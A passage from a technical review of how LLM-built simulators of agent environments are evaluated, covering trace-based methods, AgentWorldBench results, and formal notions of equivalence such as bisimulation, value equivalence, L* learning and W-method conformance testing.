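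In the terminal environment, Trace2Env averaged five model calls, 38 seconds and about 19 cents per prediction, compared with one call, 26 seconds and 4 cents for direct prediction. A million steps, which is modest for reinforcement learning, would cost about $187,000 and take more than a year if run one after another. At that speed, Trace2Env makes sense only where no emulator is possible, or for a few valuable episodes.

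### The command that worked only in the simulator

The replay test gave a much more dramatic result than the single predictions. The researchers ran 100 tasks in ALFWorld and 40 in SciWorld.

| Environment | Simulator | Success in the real environment | Success in the simulator | Success on replay | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Direct prediction | 93% | 97% | 3% | 0.03 |
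| ALFWorld | Trace2Env | 93% | 88% | 85% | 0.91 |
| SciWorld | Direct prediction | 85% | 92.5% | 45% | 0.53 |
| SciWorld | Trace2Env | 85% | 87.5% | 60% | 0.71 |

In ALFWorld, the task agent succeeded in 97% of tasks inside the directly prompted simulator, but only 3% of those action sequences worked in the real environment. A developer who chose between the simulators by the agent's success in them would have picked the wrong one.

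For example, in one episode the agent had to find two tissue boxes and place them on a coffee table. While holding the first box, it entered a command beginning with "put". ALFWorld only supports "move" for this action, and returns "Nothing happens." for "put". The directly prompted model instead output that the box was now on the table. Consistent with that false response, it then simulated the agent picking up the second box and putting it down, and marked the task complete. On replay, the first "put" did nothing, so the agent was still holding the first box and couldn't pick up the second, and every later step failed as well.

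Trace2Env returned "Nothing happens" for the same "put" and kept the box in the agent's inventory. The agent checked its inventory, tried another wording, and eventually asked for help. The help text listed "move", which the agent used to finish the task. Those actions also worked on replay. The 40 traces behind this worldbook all came from successful episodes, but some must have included failed commands, because the worldbook had rules for them.

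The 3% understates the agent's ability, because a fixed replay sends the next recorded action whatever the environment returns, which gives the agent no chance to recover. An agent acting live would have seen "Nothing happens" and could have asked for help, and the same agent solved 93% of the tasks when it acted in ALFWorld itself. But the 3% is alarming as a measure of the simulator, because an agent trained in it would earn rewards for a command that does nothing in the real environment.

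If most of the failures came from this one word, a list of valid commands in the prompt might have prevented them. The replay experiment doesn't include a direct predictor with the traces or the worldbook in its prompt, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from tracking the state and how much from knowing the commands. The SciWorld result is also less certain, because the difference between 45% and 60% is six tasks.

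### Writing the simulator as a program

In *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, Tang, Key and Ellis (2024) had an agent write a Python program to explain the agent's observations so far. The program also had to make optimistic predictions about the rewards still available, which encouraged the agent to explore. In grid worlds and planning tasks, the agent needed less experience than deep reinforcement learning, and it could transfer its knowledge to a new environment by editing the program.

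WorldCoder's agent could test its program in the environment, but *PatchWorld* (Bai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses only recorded traces. A language model reads a selection of transitions that includes both successes and failures of each type of action, then writes a program that keeps its own estimate of the hidden state. The system runs the program on recorded episodes and collects its wrong predictions. The model rewrites the program to fix them, and the system accepts the new version only if it makes fewer or less serious errors on episodes that the model didn't use to write the first version. This process took an average of 17 to 28 model calls per environment, depending on the model, and the finished program runs without any.

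The held-back episodes are necessary because many programs can reproduce the same log, including one that could simply store every recorded response. Even sensible programs that fit the same log can behave differently in other situations. In the log of 20 restarts from the previous section, the agent always updated the server soon after a failure. In one program, the server might fail at every fourth restart. In another, after the first failure, every restart of the running server might fail until somebody updates it. Both programs fit the log, and held-back episodes of the same kind would not separate them. The difference is harmless in this case, because an agent that updates the server after every third restart never reaches the situation where the programs differ.

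Bai and colleagues tested their programs by letting an agent look one step ahead. The program predicted the response to each of up to eight actions, and a language model chose among them. Across seven text environments, the agent succeeded 76.4% of the time with the program's predictions, 75.7% with a language model's predictions, and 74.4% without looking ahead. The language model's predictions used about 64,000 more tokens (pieces of text) per task. The program matched the language model, but looking ahead with it raised the success rate by only about two percentage points. Looking one step ahead is also much less demanding than training an agent for thousands of steps in the program.

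A variant of PatchWorld added a table of exact responses from the log. Its predictions were closer to the real text, but the agent's success rate fell to 72.9%. Much of a response, such as a standard phrase or the order of a list, is the same whichever action the agent takes, so predicting it correctly doesn't help the agent choose an action.

### Rebuilding the files

The shell and its tools are freely available, so a model doesn't have to write a program that imitates a terminal. Only the files are missing, and *Terminal-Universe* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recovers them from the traces of coding agents, which read and edit files as they work.

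The system goes through the recorded file operations in order and restores each file to the earliest version the trace shows. It leaves out the agent's changes so that the task is still unsolved. This recovers an average of only 2.9 files per terminal workspace, because a trace contains only what the agent opened. A second agent then adds whatever else the task seems to need, which brings the average to 22.4 files. A judge model decides whether the result gives enough context for the task. It approved 40% of the terminal workspaces before the additions and 94% after. The process produced about 37,300 usable environments.

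A rebuilt workspace is an emulator, since real software produces the responses. If an agent deletes a file, the file is gone, and no model has to keep track of the change. An unsupported command fails as it would on any machine with the same software. But about seven in eight of the files come from the second agent, not the trace, so the emulated system is partly invented. All the workspaces also run on the same version of Ubuntu Linux, whatever the original machine used. The judge checks whether a workspace is sufficient for its task, not whether it resembles the original, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the additions "cannot recover unseen project-specific content". When they examined 30 workspaces by hand, eight contained substantial material that the task didn't need, though none gave away the solution.

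The invented files were still useful for training. The researchers had a strong model solve the recovered tasks in the workspaces, then trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, on the solutions. The smaller model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of terminal tasks written by experts, rose from 46.2% to 48.7% when the workspaces held only the recovered files, and to 52.9% when they also held the invented files. Training on the original traces lowered its score, but this comparison also depends on the quality of the agents that made those traces.

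These gains are in general skill at terminal work, for which a realistic project is as good as a real one. But an agent that has to return to a particular server needs that server's actual files. Where the traces don't record part of the state, Trace2Env marks it as unknown and leaves the simulating agent to improvise, while Terminal-Universe creates a plausible file in advance.

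## What would make a simulator equivalent to the real system?

Zhou and colleagues argue that because GAP builds its copy of a machine from actual feedback, interacting with the copy is "theoretically" the same as interacting with the machine. For that to follow, four things have to be true:

- The record is true.
- The record contains everything that affects the response to any action the agent can take.
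- The copy includes the rules by which the system changes, as well as its settings.
- The system and its other users stay as they were during the recording.

If all these conditions hold, the simulator is equivalent to the real system. It starts in the same state, so its first response has the same probabilities. It then changes by the same rules, so every later response also has the same probabilities.

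### How much real feedback can establish

Feedback from the real system is good evidence that the record is accurate. If the server returned "up", "up" is the right entry. A scanning program may infer the wrong operating system version from indirect signs, but this hardly matters for a simulated scan, which should return whatever the real scan returned, including any mistakes.

An unexplained failure can show that the record is missing something. Feedback is much weaker evidence that the record is complete, even after a run of successes, because it contains only what the agent's actions happened to reveal. Whether the record is complete also depends on which actions the agent can take. A snapshot of the example server is complete for an agent that can only send queries, but not for one that can also restart it. GAP's agents had up to 1,000 actions, and a complete record would have to cover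 the effects of all of them.

An equivalent simulator must also change state by the same rules as the real system. Even if the snapshot listed the counter and its value of 3, it wouldn't show that the next restart will fail. A trace is better evidence of the rules because it pairs actions with results, but it covers only the actions somebody tried. In Zhou and colleagues' formal description, the varied machines differ only in their transition probabilities, but the saved settings determine those probabilities only for scans.

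The last condition is about the future, which no record covers. If a colleague also restarts the server sometimes, an agent that counts only its own restarts will eventually make the fourth restart by accident. Old logs may show how often the colleague used to restart it, but the colleague can change habits. Zhou and colleagues largely avoided this problem by using isolated virtual machines.

So the argument works well for GAP's simulated scans, but for actions that change the machine it depends on the designer's rules.

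### From matching the log to matching every response

The weakest thing "equivalent" could mean is that the simulator reproduces the log. Let D be the log, with entries (h, a, o) in which the action a followed the history h and the system returned o. Then the requirement is

M̂(h, a) = o for every (h, a, o) in D.

A program that stores the log and looks up the answers would reproduce the log. The real system might not if its responses are partly random, because the same actions can turn out differently the next time. Suppose a download succeeds nine times in ten, and the log contains one attempt, which succeeded. A simulator in which downloads always succeed would reproduce this log every time.

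A stronger requirement is that the simulator has the right probabilities in the situations that the log covers:

P̂(o | h, a) = P(o | h, a) for every (h, a) in D and every o.

This requirement rules out the download that never fails. It also rules out the table from CyGIL's method, which gave every restart of the running server a 0.85 chance of success, when the real chance after an update and a known number of restarts is either 1 or 0. But the requirement doesn't cover situations that are missing from the log. If the server's operator always updated it after three restarts, a simulator in which the server never fails would match every probability in the log, however many years the log covers. That simulator will be wrong the first time an agent tries a fourth restart without updating the server first.

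The deleted file from the previous section is a similar case. A simulator that leaves the file in place still gives the right response to the delete command, and the log may contain no later attempt to read the file.

To rule out these cases, the simulator has to match the responses to every possible sequence of actions:

P̂(o₀, …, oₙ | a₀, …, aₙ₋₁) = P(o₀, …, oₙ | a₀, …, aₙ₋₁)

for every n, every sequence of actions and every sequence of observations. This is what GAP's claim amounts to if we take it literally. If it holds, no agent can tell from its interactions whether it is in the simulator or the live system. Under a policy π, the probability of a history is

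Pr(hₙ) = P(o₀) ∏ₜ π(aₜ | hₜ) P(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ),

where the product runs over the steps up to n. The policy is the same in both systems, and so are the probabilities of the responses, so every history is equally likely in both. If the rewards depend only on what the agent sees and does, every policy also gets the same score in both, and the sim-to-real gap is zero.

The simulator can still be very different inside. The real server has leftover files, but a program that stores a status and a number from 0 to 3 can give exactly the same responses.

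### Matching the states as well

Bisimulation, a concept from computer science, compares the states behind the responses. Put the states of both systems together and sort them into groups. The sorting is a bisimulation if any two states in the same group look the same, earn the same rewards and lead to the same groups with the same probabilities. For a live state s and a simulator state ŝ in one group, this means

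O(o | s) = Ô(o | ŝ), R(s, a) = R̂(ŝ, a) and P(C | s, a) = P̂(C | ŝ, a)

for every observation o, action a and group C, where P(C | s, a) is the total probability of landing somewhere in C. The two systems are bisimilar if some sorting of this kind puts their starting states in the same group.

An equivalent simulator only has to keep the differences between real states that eventually affect a response or a reward. For example, all the states in which the real server is up and has one leftover file can share a group with the simulator's state (up, 1), whatever the file's name or size.

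Bisimilar systems respond alike to every sequence of actions, but systems that respond alike are not always bisimilar. For example, a server's first restart after an update might fail half the time. The update could pick the outcome at random and store it in a hidden file, or the restart could pick it. An agent that can't return the server to an earlier state could never tell these designs apart, because every sequence of actions has the same possible responses with the same probabilities. But the designs are not bisimilar, because with the hidden file the updated server is in a state where the restart is certain to fail or one where it is certain to succeed, whereas without the file it is in a single state where either outcome is equally likely.

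This matters if the agent plans by saving the simulator's state and trying different actions from it. Suppose an engineer saves the state just after an update and tries the restart 100 times from that state. All 100 attempts have the same outcome with the hidden file, but about 50 fail without it. For a system with no randomness and a known starting state, such as the original example server, bisimulation is equivalent to matching every action sequence.

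Exact bisimulation is also unforgiving. If an action really works 60% of the time, a simulator that puts the figure at 61% fails the definition just as a simulator that puts it at 10% does. Approximate bisimulation allows an error of up to ε:

|R(s, a) − R̂(ŝ, a)| ≤ ε and |P(C | s, a) − P̂(C | ŝ, a)| ≤ ε,

with the same allowance for the probabilities of observations. With ε = 0.01, 61% passes and 10% doesn't. When the probabilities come from a finite log, this is usually the most anyone can hope for. The allowance applies to each step, however, and small errors can add up over a long run.

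### Equivalent for what purpose?

A simulator can be equivalent to the real system for one task and useless for another. Suppose every response from the server includes the time, and the simulator prints a random but valid time instead. The simulator then fails every exact definition above. This makes no difference if the agent's job is to apply configuration changes, because the score depends only on restarts, failures and updates, and the best policy doesn't use the time. But if the job is to work out from the log which of two changes came just before a crash, the agent needs the real timestamps. The simulated ones are random, so an agent trained on them would learn to ignore timestamps.

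One way to build the purpose into the definition comes from Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. The value of a state is the total discounted reward that a policy can expect from there on. Many planning methods start with a guess v at the value of every state and improve it by looking one step ahead:

T_π v(s) = E[ R(s, A) + γ v(S′) ].

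Here A is the action that the policy π chooses in state s, and S′ is the state that follows. The operation T_π is called the Bellman operator. A model and the real system are value equivalent for a set of policies Π and a set of functions V if

T̂_π v = T_π v for every π in Π and every v in V.

A model can satisfy this and still predict the wrong outcomes. Suppose an action in the real system leads with equal probability to a state worth 10 points or to one worth nothing, while in the model it always leads to a third state, worth 5. The one-step calculation gives the same answer in both, although the model never produces either real outcome. Adding to V a function that equals 1 in the 10-point state and 0 everywhere else exposes the difference, because the function's average after the action is one half in the real system and zero in the model.

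Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies or functions can never enlarge the set of value-equivalent models. With all policies and all functions, only the true model is left, provided that the designer's range of possible models includes it. They also show how quickly the choice can narrow. If the rewards are known, and there are m policies and k functions, none of which is a combination of the others, the transition probabilities can vary in at most

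|S| (|S||A| − mk)

independent directions, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The example server has five states that it can actually reach and three actions. With three policies and one function, the limit is 60. Each further function lowers it by 15, so with five functions nothing is left to vary.

Because a model has limited capacity, there is a case for aiming for less than the true model. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) points out that the usual ways of fitting a model ignore how it will be used, so it may reproduce irrelevant parts of the environment. Grimm and colleagues prove that the model that best predicts transitions can fail to be value equivalent even when another model of the same type would be. Π, the set of policies for which the model must be equivalent, is hard to choose because training keeps producing new policies, and a model that is equivalent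 for the old ones may not be equivalent for the next. The definition also assumes that the model and the system share the same states, so it doesn't help a designer who doesn't know about the counter.

### Getting the order right

A developer who only wants to pick the best of several policies needs less than this. The simulator just has to put them in the right order:

Ĵ(π₁) > Ĵ(π₂) exactly when J(π₁) > J(π₂), for all π₁ and π₂ in Π.

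Suppose a simulator of the server models the counter correctly but deducts 4 points for a failure instead of 5. On the real server, updating after every third restart earns an average of 0.5 points a step, updating after every second earns 0.33, updating after every restart earns 0, and never updating loses 0.5. In the simulator, never updating loses only 0.25, but the four policies rank in the same order. The 0.85 table, by contrast, ranks never updating first.

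Language models used as simulators can rank agents roughly correctly but get their scores badly wrong. In *Beyond State Consistency*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared agents in simulated and real versions of WebShop and of TextWorld, a text adventure game. With a simulator trained only to predict the next response, the rank correlation between simulated and real results was 0.95 in WebShop and 0.85 in TextWorld, where 1 means an identical order. But in TextWorld a very small agent, Qwen3-0.6B, solved 85 of 200 tasks in the simulator, and none of those successes was real. The simulator would therefore have been mostly reliable for choosing between agents, but badly misleading about whether the small agent was good enough.

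### Getting the same behaviour from the agent

Huang and colleagues propose a different standard, which they call functional consistency. The agent should be equally likely to take each action after the simulated response as after the real one:

π( · | hₜ, aₜ, ôₜ₊₁) = π( · | hₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁) for every t,

where ôₜ₊₁ is the simulated response and oₜ₊₁ the real one. Imagine an agent shopping for a particular item. One simulated page reproduces almost everything but leaves out that item. Another leaves out several other products but includes it. The second page is less like the original, but it is the one on which the agent clicks the right thing.

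Measures of textual similarity drop more when a response loses irrelevant material than when it loses the target. Huang and colleagues removed one or the other from real responses and scored the results. BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meanings of two texts, gave 0.97 when the target was missing and 0.86 when the irrelevant material was missing. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, gave 0.82 and 0.47, respectively.

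Most agents don't reveal the probabilities of all their possible actions, so Huang and colleagues use an approximation. They take the next action from the log and measure how likely a fixed reference agent is to choose it after the real response and after the simulated one. The closer the two likelihoods, the higher the simulator's reward in training. In WebShop, the share of exactly correct responses stayed at 79% after this training. But of the tasks that the agent Qwen3-8B solved in the real shop, the share that also succeeded on replay rose from 34.5% to 48.3%.

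That is a rise from 10 to 14 of 29 tasks after a single training run, so it is weak evidence for the method. Before training, four in five of the simulator's responses were exactly right, yet the agent still lost about two-thirds of its real successes. The consistency ratio from the previous section does not show this loss because it compares only totals. The ratio was 0.83 for the same agent and simulator because the replayed actions also solved 14 tasks that the agent had failed in the real shop.

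A simulator is equivalent in this sense only for a particular agent. Qwen3-8B was also the reference agent in that experiment. When Ministral-3-8B replaced it as the reference agent, Qwen3-8B's gain disappeared, although the larger Qwen3-32B did better than before. GAP's agent reads only a list of numbers that a language model called Sentence-BERT computes from a scan's text, so this agent cannot distinguish two scans with the same numbers. Another agent might treat them differently.

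An agent can behave the same way in a simulator and on the real system but earn different rewards. For example, a policy that always restarts the server behaves identically in every simulator, including one in which the server never fails. It would gain 1 point per restart in that simulator but lose half a point per restart on the real server. A useful standard therefore has to cover rewards as well as the agent's choices.

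### What has to match in AgentWorldBench

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) introduced AgentWorldBench, a benchmark of 2,170 responses from real environments in seven areas: terminals, software engineering, calls to outside tools, web search, Android phones, websites and desktop computers. The simulator predicts each response from the real history and the agent's action. GPT-5.2 then scores the prediction against the real response for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality.

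The judge is stricter about some content than about the rest. The result of a computation must match exactly, and so must text that the agent has just told the terminal to print. Software versions and files that existed before the episode began only have to be plausible, because a simulator can't be expected to predict the exact version of a compiler. Timestamps, process numbers and memory addresses only need a valid format and range, so a process number of 42731 is acceptable even if the real one was 18204.

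This makes sense for an agent that reads a process number and uses it in its next command, because any number will do as long as the simulator keeps using it. In a replay test, however, a recorded command to stop process 42731 fails in a real terminal where the number is 18204, even though an agent acting live would have read the right number. Treating versions as background, as AgentWorldBench does, would be a serious mistake for GAP, where the version is part of the answer because it can determine whether a machine has the vulnerability at all.

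When the benchmark came out in June 2026, Qwen-AgentWorld-397B-A17B, which the Qwen Team had trained specifically as a simulator, had the best overall score, 58.7 out of 100. GPT-5.4 came next with 58.3. Web search was by far the hardest area, with a best score of 37.8, compared with 70.1 for tool calls. This fits the conditions at the start of the section, because search results depend on pages that the history doesn't contain and that keep changing.

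A score of 58.7 depends partly on how strict the judge is, so it isn't the percentage of responses that were right. The Qwen Team tried three judges, which ranked the simulators almost identically but differed in strictness, with GPT-5.2 the strictest. Which simulator is best also depends on what has to match. The team ran separate fixed-rule checks of whether a simulator follows instructions, reproduces errors and stays consistent over a long history. GPT-5.4 came first on these with 72.9, and the winner of the main benchmark came fourth with 67.1.

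*From Traces to Agentic Worlds* reports newer results for four of the seven areas, from experiments in October 2026. The table shows the best June score in each area next to the best scores from the main October comparison, with and without access to recorded traces.

| Area | Best in June | Best in October, no traces | Best in October, with traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminals | 59.2 | 62.1 | 65.4 |
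| Software engineering | 68.5 | 69.9 | 70.6 |
| Android phones | 61.7 | 62.8 | 66.5 |
| Websites | 54.7 | 55.4 | 59.6 |

Even without traces, the October systems scored up to three points higher than the best models in June. Traces added another three or four points in every area except software engineering, where they added less than one. In the terminal environment, the score was still rising at 36 traces, when the researchers ran out of suitable ones. The comparison somewhat overstates the October systems' improvement, because the software engineering and Android traces were other episodes from the benchmark itself. Still, real feedback clearly makes a simulator more accurate, though the simulator may remain far from equivalent to the real system.

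## Can testing show that a simulator is equivalent?

An equivalent simulator has to match the live system for every sequence of actions, but there are infinitely many sequences and an engineer can test only some of them. Edward Moore's *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956) covers machines with a finite number of states and no randomness, like the example server. Moore proved that for any such machine and any finite experiment on it, there is another machine that behaves differently but would have given the same results.

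Suppose an engineer updates a server, restarts it k times, and finds it up every time. The server may never fail, but the evidence fits equally well with a counter that takes it down at restart k + 1. One more successful restart would rule out that counter, but not one that takes the server down at restart k + 2. Vaandrager and Melse (2024) make the general point in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* that if the longest test has N actions, a system could match the model for N actions, then do something else, and still pass every test.

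Testing can prove equivalence only if the engineer also assumes something about the system, usually a limit on its number of states.

### What a limit on the number of states buys

Suppose an engineer knows that a server has at most m states. The engineer updates it and restarts it m times, and every restart succeeds. Including the starting state, this gives a sequence of m + 1 states, so at least one state occurs twice. Restarting from the same state always has the same result, so the server is in a loop, and the engineer has already seen every restart in that loop succeed. This proves that every later restart will succeed too.

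That covers only restarts. With several actions, the engineer has to try them in every order. A simulator with n states is equivalent to a live system with at most m states if the two agree on every sequence of n + m − 1 actions.

This proves equivalence, but only if the limit is correct. Suppose the server in the simulator never fails, so the simulator needs only one state, and the engineer believes that the live server has at most three. The engineer has to try every sequence of three actions, each starting from a freshly updated server that is up. With three actions to choose from, there are 27 sequences. The simulator and the live server agree on all of them, because none is long enough to include a fourth restart. The live server actually has five states, so the engineer is wrong to conclude that the two are equivalent.

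The right limit is hard to know for software that nobody can inspect. Vaandrager and Melse point out that each extra yes-or-no variable in a program can double the number of states, so ten of them could multiply it by 1,024. A high limit is safer, but it soon requires too many sequences to test. For a five-state simulator and a server with up to eight states, the engineer would have to try 531,441 sequences of 12 actions each.

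### Learning a machine with L*

Dana Angluin's L* algorithm (1987) needs far fewer tests because it uses earlier answers to choose the next question. It builds a model from scratch by asking a "teacher" two kinds of question. In a membership query, Angluin's learner asks whether a string of symbols belongs to an unknown set. *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026), which gives a computer-checked proof of the original algorithm, notes that researchers later extended it to machines with outputs. For those machines, the learner sends a sequence of actions and gets back the responses. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete model, and the teacher either accepts it or returns a counterexample, a sequence that the model gets wrong.

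A smaller server, for example, has restarting as its only action and fails on every third restart. It needs three states, one for each position of its restart counter. Every query begins with a fresh copy of the server.

L* finds that the server is up after one restart and after two. These results don't distinguish a fresh server from one that has restarted once, so L* proposes a one-state model in which the server never fails. The teacher returns a counterexample in which the third restart takes the real server down.

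L* adds the counterexample to its table, along with the shorter sequences that begin it. There is now a contradiction. A fresh server and a server with one restart behind it both stay up at the next restart, so L* had treated them as the same state. But at the restart after that, the first stays up and the second goes down. L* adds a column for this later response:

| Restarts so far | Next restart | The one after |
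|---|---|---|
| 0 | up | up |
| 1 | up | down |
| 2 | down | up |
| 3 | up | up |
| 4 | up | down |

The table has three different rows, so the new model has three states. The row for three restarts is the same as the row for none, so the third restart leads back to the first state. Before proposing the model, L* checks that the table is closed (one more action never leads to a new kind of row) and consistent (rows that match still match after one more action). This table passes both checks, and the teacher accepts the model.

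L* always finds the smallest correct model. *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) explains that the algorithm's running time grows only polynomially with the size of that model and the length of the longest counterexample.

The difficulty is finding a teacher, because anyone who could answer an equivalence query would already know whether a simulator is equivalent to the live system. Membership queries can't replace equivalence queries, because any finite number of them is a finite experiment of the kind Moore described. According to *A Detailed Account of Compositional Automata Learning through Alphabet Refinement* (2025), engineers who use L* on a real system run the membership queries as tests and approximate the equivalence queries with more tests, which look for counterexamples. Vaandrager and Melse call this search the main bottleneck in practice.

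### The W-method

Conformance testing means checking a system against a model by testing. *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines* (Chow, 1978) gives a method guaranteed to find any difference between a known machine with n states and an unknown one with at most m. Chow's known machine was a software design, and the unknown one was the correct version implied by the written requirements. The same method works for a known simulator and an unknown live system.

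Each test has three parts. The prefix takes the system to a particular state and may add one action, so that together the prefixes cover every action in every state of the simulator. The suffix comes from a set W of sequences that tell the simulator's states apart, which gives the W-method its name. Between them comes a middle sequence of up to m − n actions. If P is the set of prefixes and X the set of actions, the full set of tests is

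P · ({ε} ∪ X ∪ X² ∪ … ∪ Xᵐ⁻ⁿ) · W,

where ε is the empty sequence and the dots between the sets mean joining sequences end to end.

A correct five-state simulator of the example server has 16 prefixes: the empty one, and one for each of the three actions in each of the five states. A single suffix, a query followed by three restarts, is enough. The query shows whether the server is up, and the restarts show how soon it fails. If the engineer assumes that the live server has no extra states, passing 16 tests proves that the two are equivalent. If the live server could have up to three extra states, there are 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 middle sequences and at most 640 tests, compared with 531,441 for trying everything.

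The middle sequences are necessary because an extra state might respond to every suffix just as a known state does, and behave differently only a few actions later. Suppose we group together the live system's states that respond identically to every suffix. If the system has passed the tests, there are at least n groups. Allowing one more action before the suffix splits at least one of these groups, unless every state already has its own. If one more action splits nothing, further actions won't either. There are at most m states, so m − n extra actions are enough to separate them all.

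But the number of middle sequences grows exponentially with the number of extra states. With ten actions and up to three extra states, each pairing of a prefix with a suffix has 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 middle sequences. With up to four extra states, it has 11,111. A five-state simulator with ten actions has 51 prefixes, so even with one suffix and three extra states there could be 56,661 tests. At ten actions per test and CyGIL's 16 seconds per action, they would take about 105 days. With the 1,000 actions of GAP's largest experiment and three extra states, each pairing would have more than a billion middle sequences.

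Chow tried the method by hand on three designs, assuming each time that there were no extra states. A module of a process control system, with five states and four inputs, needed 48 tests, which revealed a subtle error that following every transition once could have missed. A graphics command language with seven states and 18 inputs needed about 400 tests. So the method is practical for small machines if the assumed number of states is right, but Chow says this number is a human guess. Chow also assumes that no hidden counter affects what the system does next, unless the counter's range is small enough to write out its values as separate states.

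### Guarantees for larger systems

Vaandrager and Melse replaced the limit on the number of states with a limit on how far away the extra states are. They assume that a tester can reach every state of the system by following one of a known set of sequences, usually those that reach the model's own states, and then taking at most k more actions. They proved that the W-method's tests already cover all such systems. For example, researchers had learned a 55-state model with 13 inputs from a server's networking software. For that model with k = 2, the old guarantee covers systems with up to 57 states, while the new one uses the same tests and covers some systems with as many as 9,309.

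Their turnstile example shows why the distance matters. The correct turnstile has two states, locked and unlocked, and two inputs, inserting a coin and pushing the bar. A different method produces five tests that reveal every fault in versions with up to three states. A faulty version with five states passes all five tests but fails on a sequence of only four inputs: coin, push, coin, push. All its extra states are one input away from the two that the tester knows how to reach, so the W-method with k = 1 would have found the fault.

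*Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) proves a similar guarantee for a more general class of automata, with the original W-method as a special case.

Neither kind of limit helps much with a fault that takes a long time to appear. If a server fails at its hundredth restart, a tester has to restart it 99 times to reach the state just before the failure, and a tester whose simulator never fails has no reason to go that far. Moore's example was a combination lock, a machine that behaves differently only after one exact sequence of actions. With ten possible actions and a combination six actions long, a tester might have to try a million sequences to find it.

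Vaandrager and Melse consider it an open question how often real faults lie close to known states. They cite one encouraging experiment, in which Hübner and colleagues planted bugs in a speed monitor and an airbag controller. Test suites from the W-method and a closely related method were significantly better than random testing at finding the bugs, even when the bugs broke the assumption about the number of states.

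### Resets and randomness

These methods also need a reliable way to return the system to its starting state before each test. In an emulator, the engineer can restore a saved copy of the virtual machine. A live system may not allow this, because nobody can unsend an email or undo what other users have done. An incomplete reset is easy to overlook. If the engineer resets the example server by restarting it, the counter carries over from one test to the next. The same test then sometimes passes and sometimes fails, so the server appears to behave randomly.

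The W-method doesn't apply to systems that really are random, because a single run of a test shows only one of its possible results. The engineer can still repeat the test and put an upper limit on the failure rate. In CyGIL's case, the trained agent succeeded in 50 runs out of 50. If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of 50 successes is (1 − p)⁵⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.058. The upper limit is therefore about 6% at 95% confidence. Lowering it to 1% would take 299 successes in a row. The agent also succeeded in all ten runs in each altered version of the network, which gives an upper limit of about 26% for each version.

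These limits apply only to the conditions of the test. Proving equivalence for a random system would require comparing probabilities as well as looking for failures. If an action works 60% of the time, measuring that rate to within one percentage point at 95% confidence takes about 9,200 attempts. The engineer would have to repeat this for every action after every relevant history.

Random tests can also stand in for L*'s equivalence queries. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1987) compares equivalence queries with learning from random samples, where the goal is a model that is "probably approximately correct". For example, if a model passes 299 random tests, the engineer can be 95% confident that it is wrong on at most 1% of tests drawn in the same way. But that 1% could include what the agent will do. Suppose a server fails at its tenth restart, and each test consists of ten actions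 chosen at random from three, one of which is a restart. Only one test in 59,049 consists entirely of restarts, so a simulator in which the server never fails would almost certainly pass all 299 tests. An agent that only restarts the server would reach the failure at its tenth action.

### What no amount of output can show

Some facts about a system are impossible to recover from its responses, however many the engineer collects. Control engineers call a model structurally identifiable if perfect, unlimited measurements of its output would determine all its parameters. Suppose the time a server takes to answer a request is t = w/s, where w is the amount of work in the request and s is the processor's speed. If every answer takes two seconds, w could be 200 units and s 100 units per second, or w could be 400 and s 200. More requests will only confirm the ratio. This doesn't matter while the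 agent can only send requests, since both versions give the same responses. But if somebody moves the software to a processor with a speed of 400, one version predicts half a second and the other a full second. To find out beforehand which is right, the engineer would have to measure the work or the speed in some other way.

### Testing whether a learned model keeps track of the state

The same theory about telling states apart has led to tests for models that learn from recorded sequences. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) starts from the Myhill-Nerode theorem of the 1950s, which implies that for any two different states of a minimal machine, some sequence of actions is possible from one but not the other. That sequence can be long, so checking a model's next step may be a weak test of whether it has identified the state.

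A simple example is a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players keep dropping discs until the board is full. A model that picks a column at random, regardless of the state of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. It is almost perfect by the standard of next-step prediction, even though it contains no information about the game.

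Vafa and colleagues proposed two better tests. The first, compression, takes two sequences that lead to the same state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. The score is the share of pairs that the model treats alike. The second, distinction, takes two sequences that lead to different states and checks whether the model finds the continuations that are allowed after one but not the other.

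The researchers tried these tests on language-model-style networks trained on routes through Manhattan, with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. Each route consisted of a starting point, a destination and a list of turns. They took the start and end points from taxi records and generated the turns in three ways: the shortest path, the shortest path after randomly changing the street lengths, or a random walk. The distinction column gives the share of truly separating continuations that the model recognized.

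| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Compression | Distinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with altered lengths | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

All three models chose a legal next turn nearly every time, and at least 96% of their complete routes were valid. The first model found the shortest path 97% of the time. But when two routes led to the same intersection with the same destination ahead, the first model treated them alike in only a tenth of cases.

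The researchers also drew the map that each model's routes implied. The random-walk model's map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. To check whether random errors could explain this, they added errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model's. The map from those routes was much closer to the real Manhattan, so random errors alone did not explain the model's map.

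The faults mattered once the models had to leave their usual routes. When the researchers replaced 1% of the shortest-path model's turns with other legal turns, its share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. The random-walk model's share stayed at 99%, and was still 74% when they replaced three-quarters of its turns. The variety of its training routes may not be the only reason, because it was also a larger network and had trained on about 30 times as many routes. But the board game Othello gave a similar result. The older tests had shown little difference between a model trained on artificial games and one trained on championship games, but on both new tests the first did well and the second did poorly.

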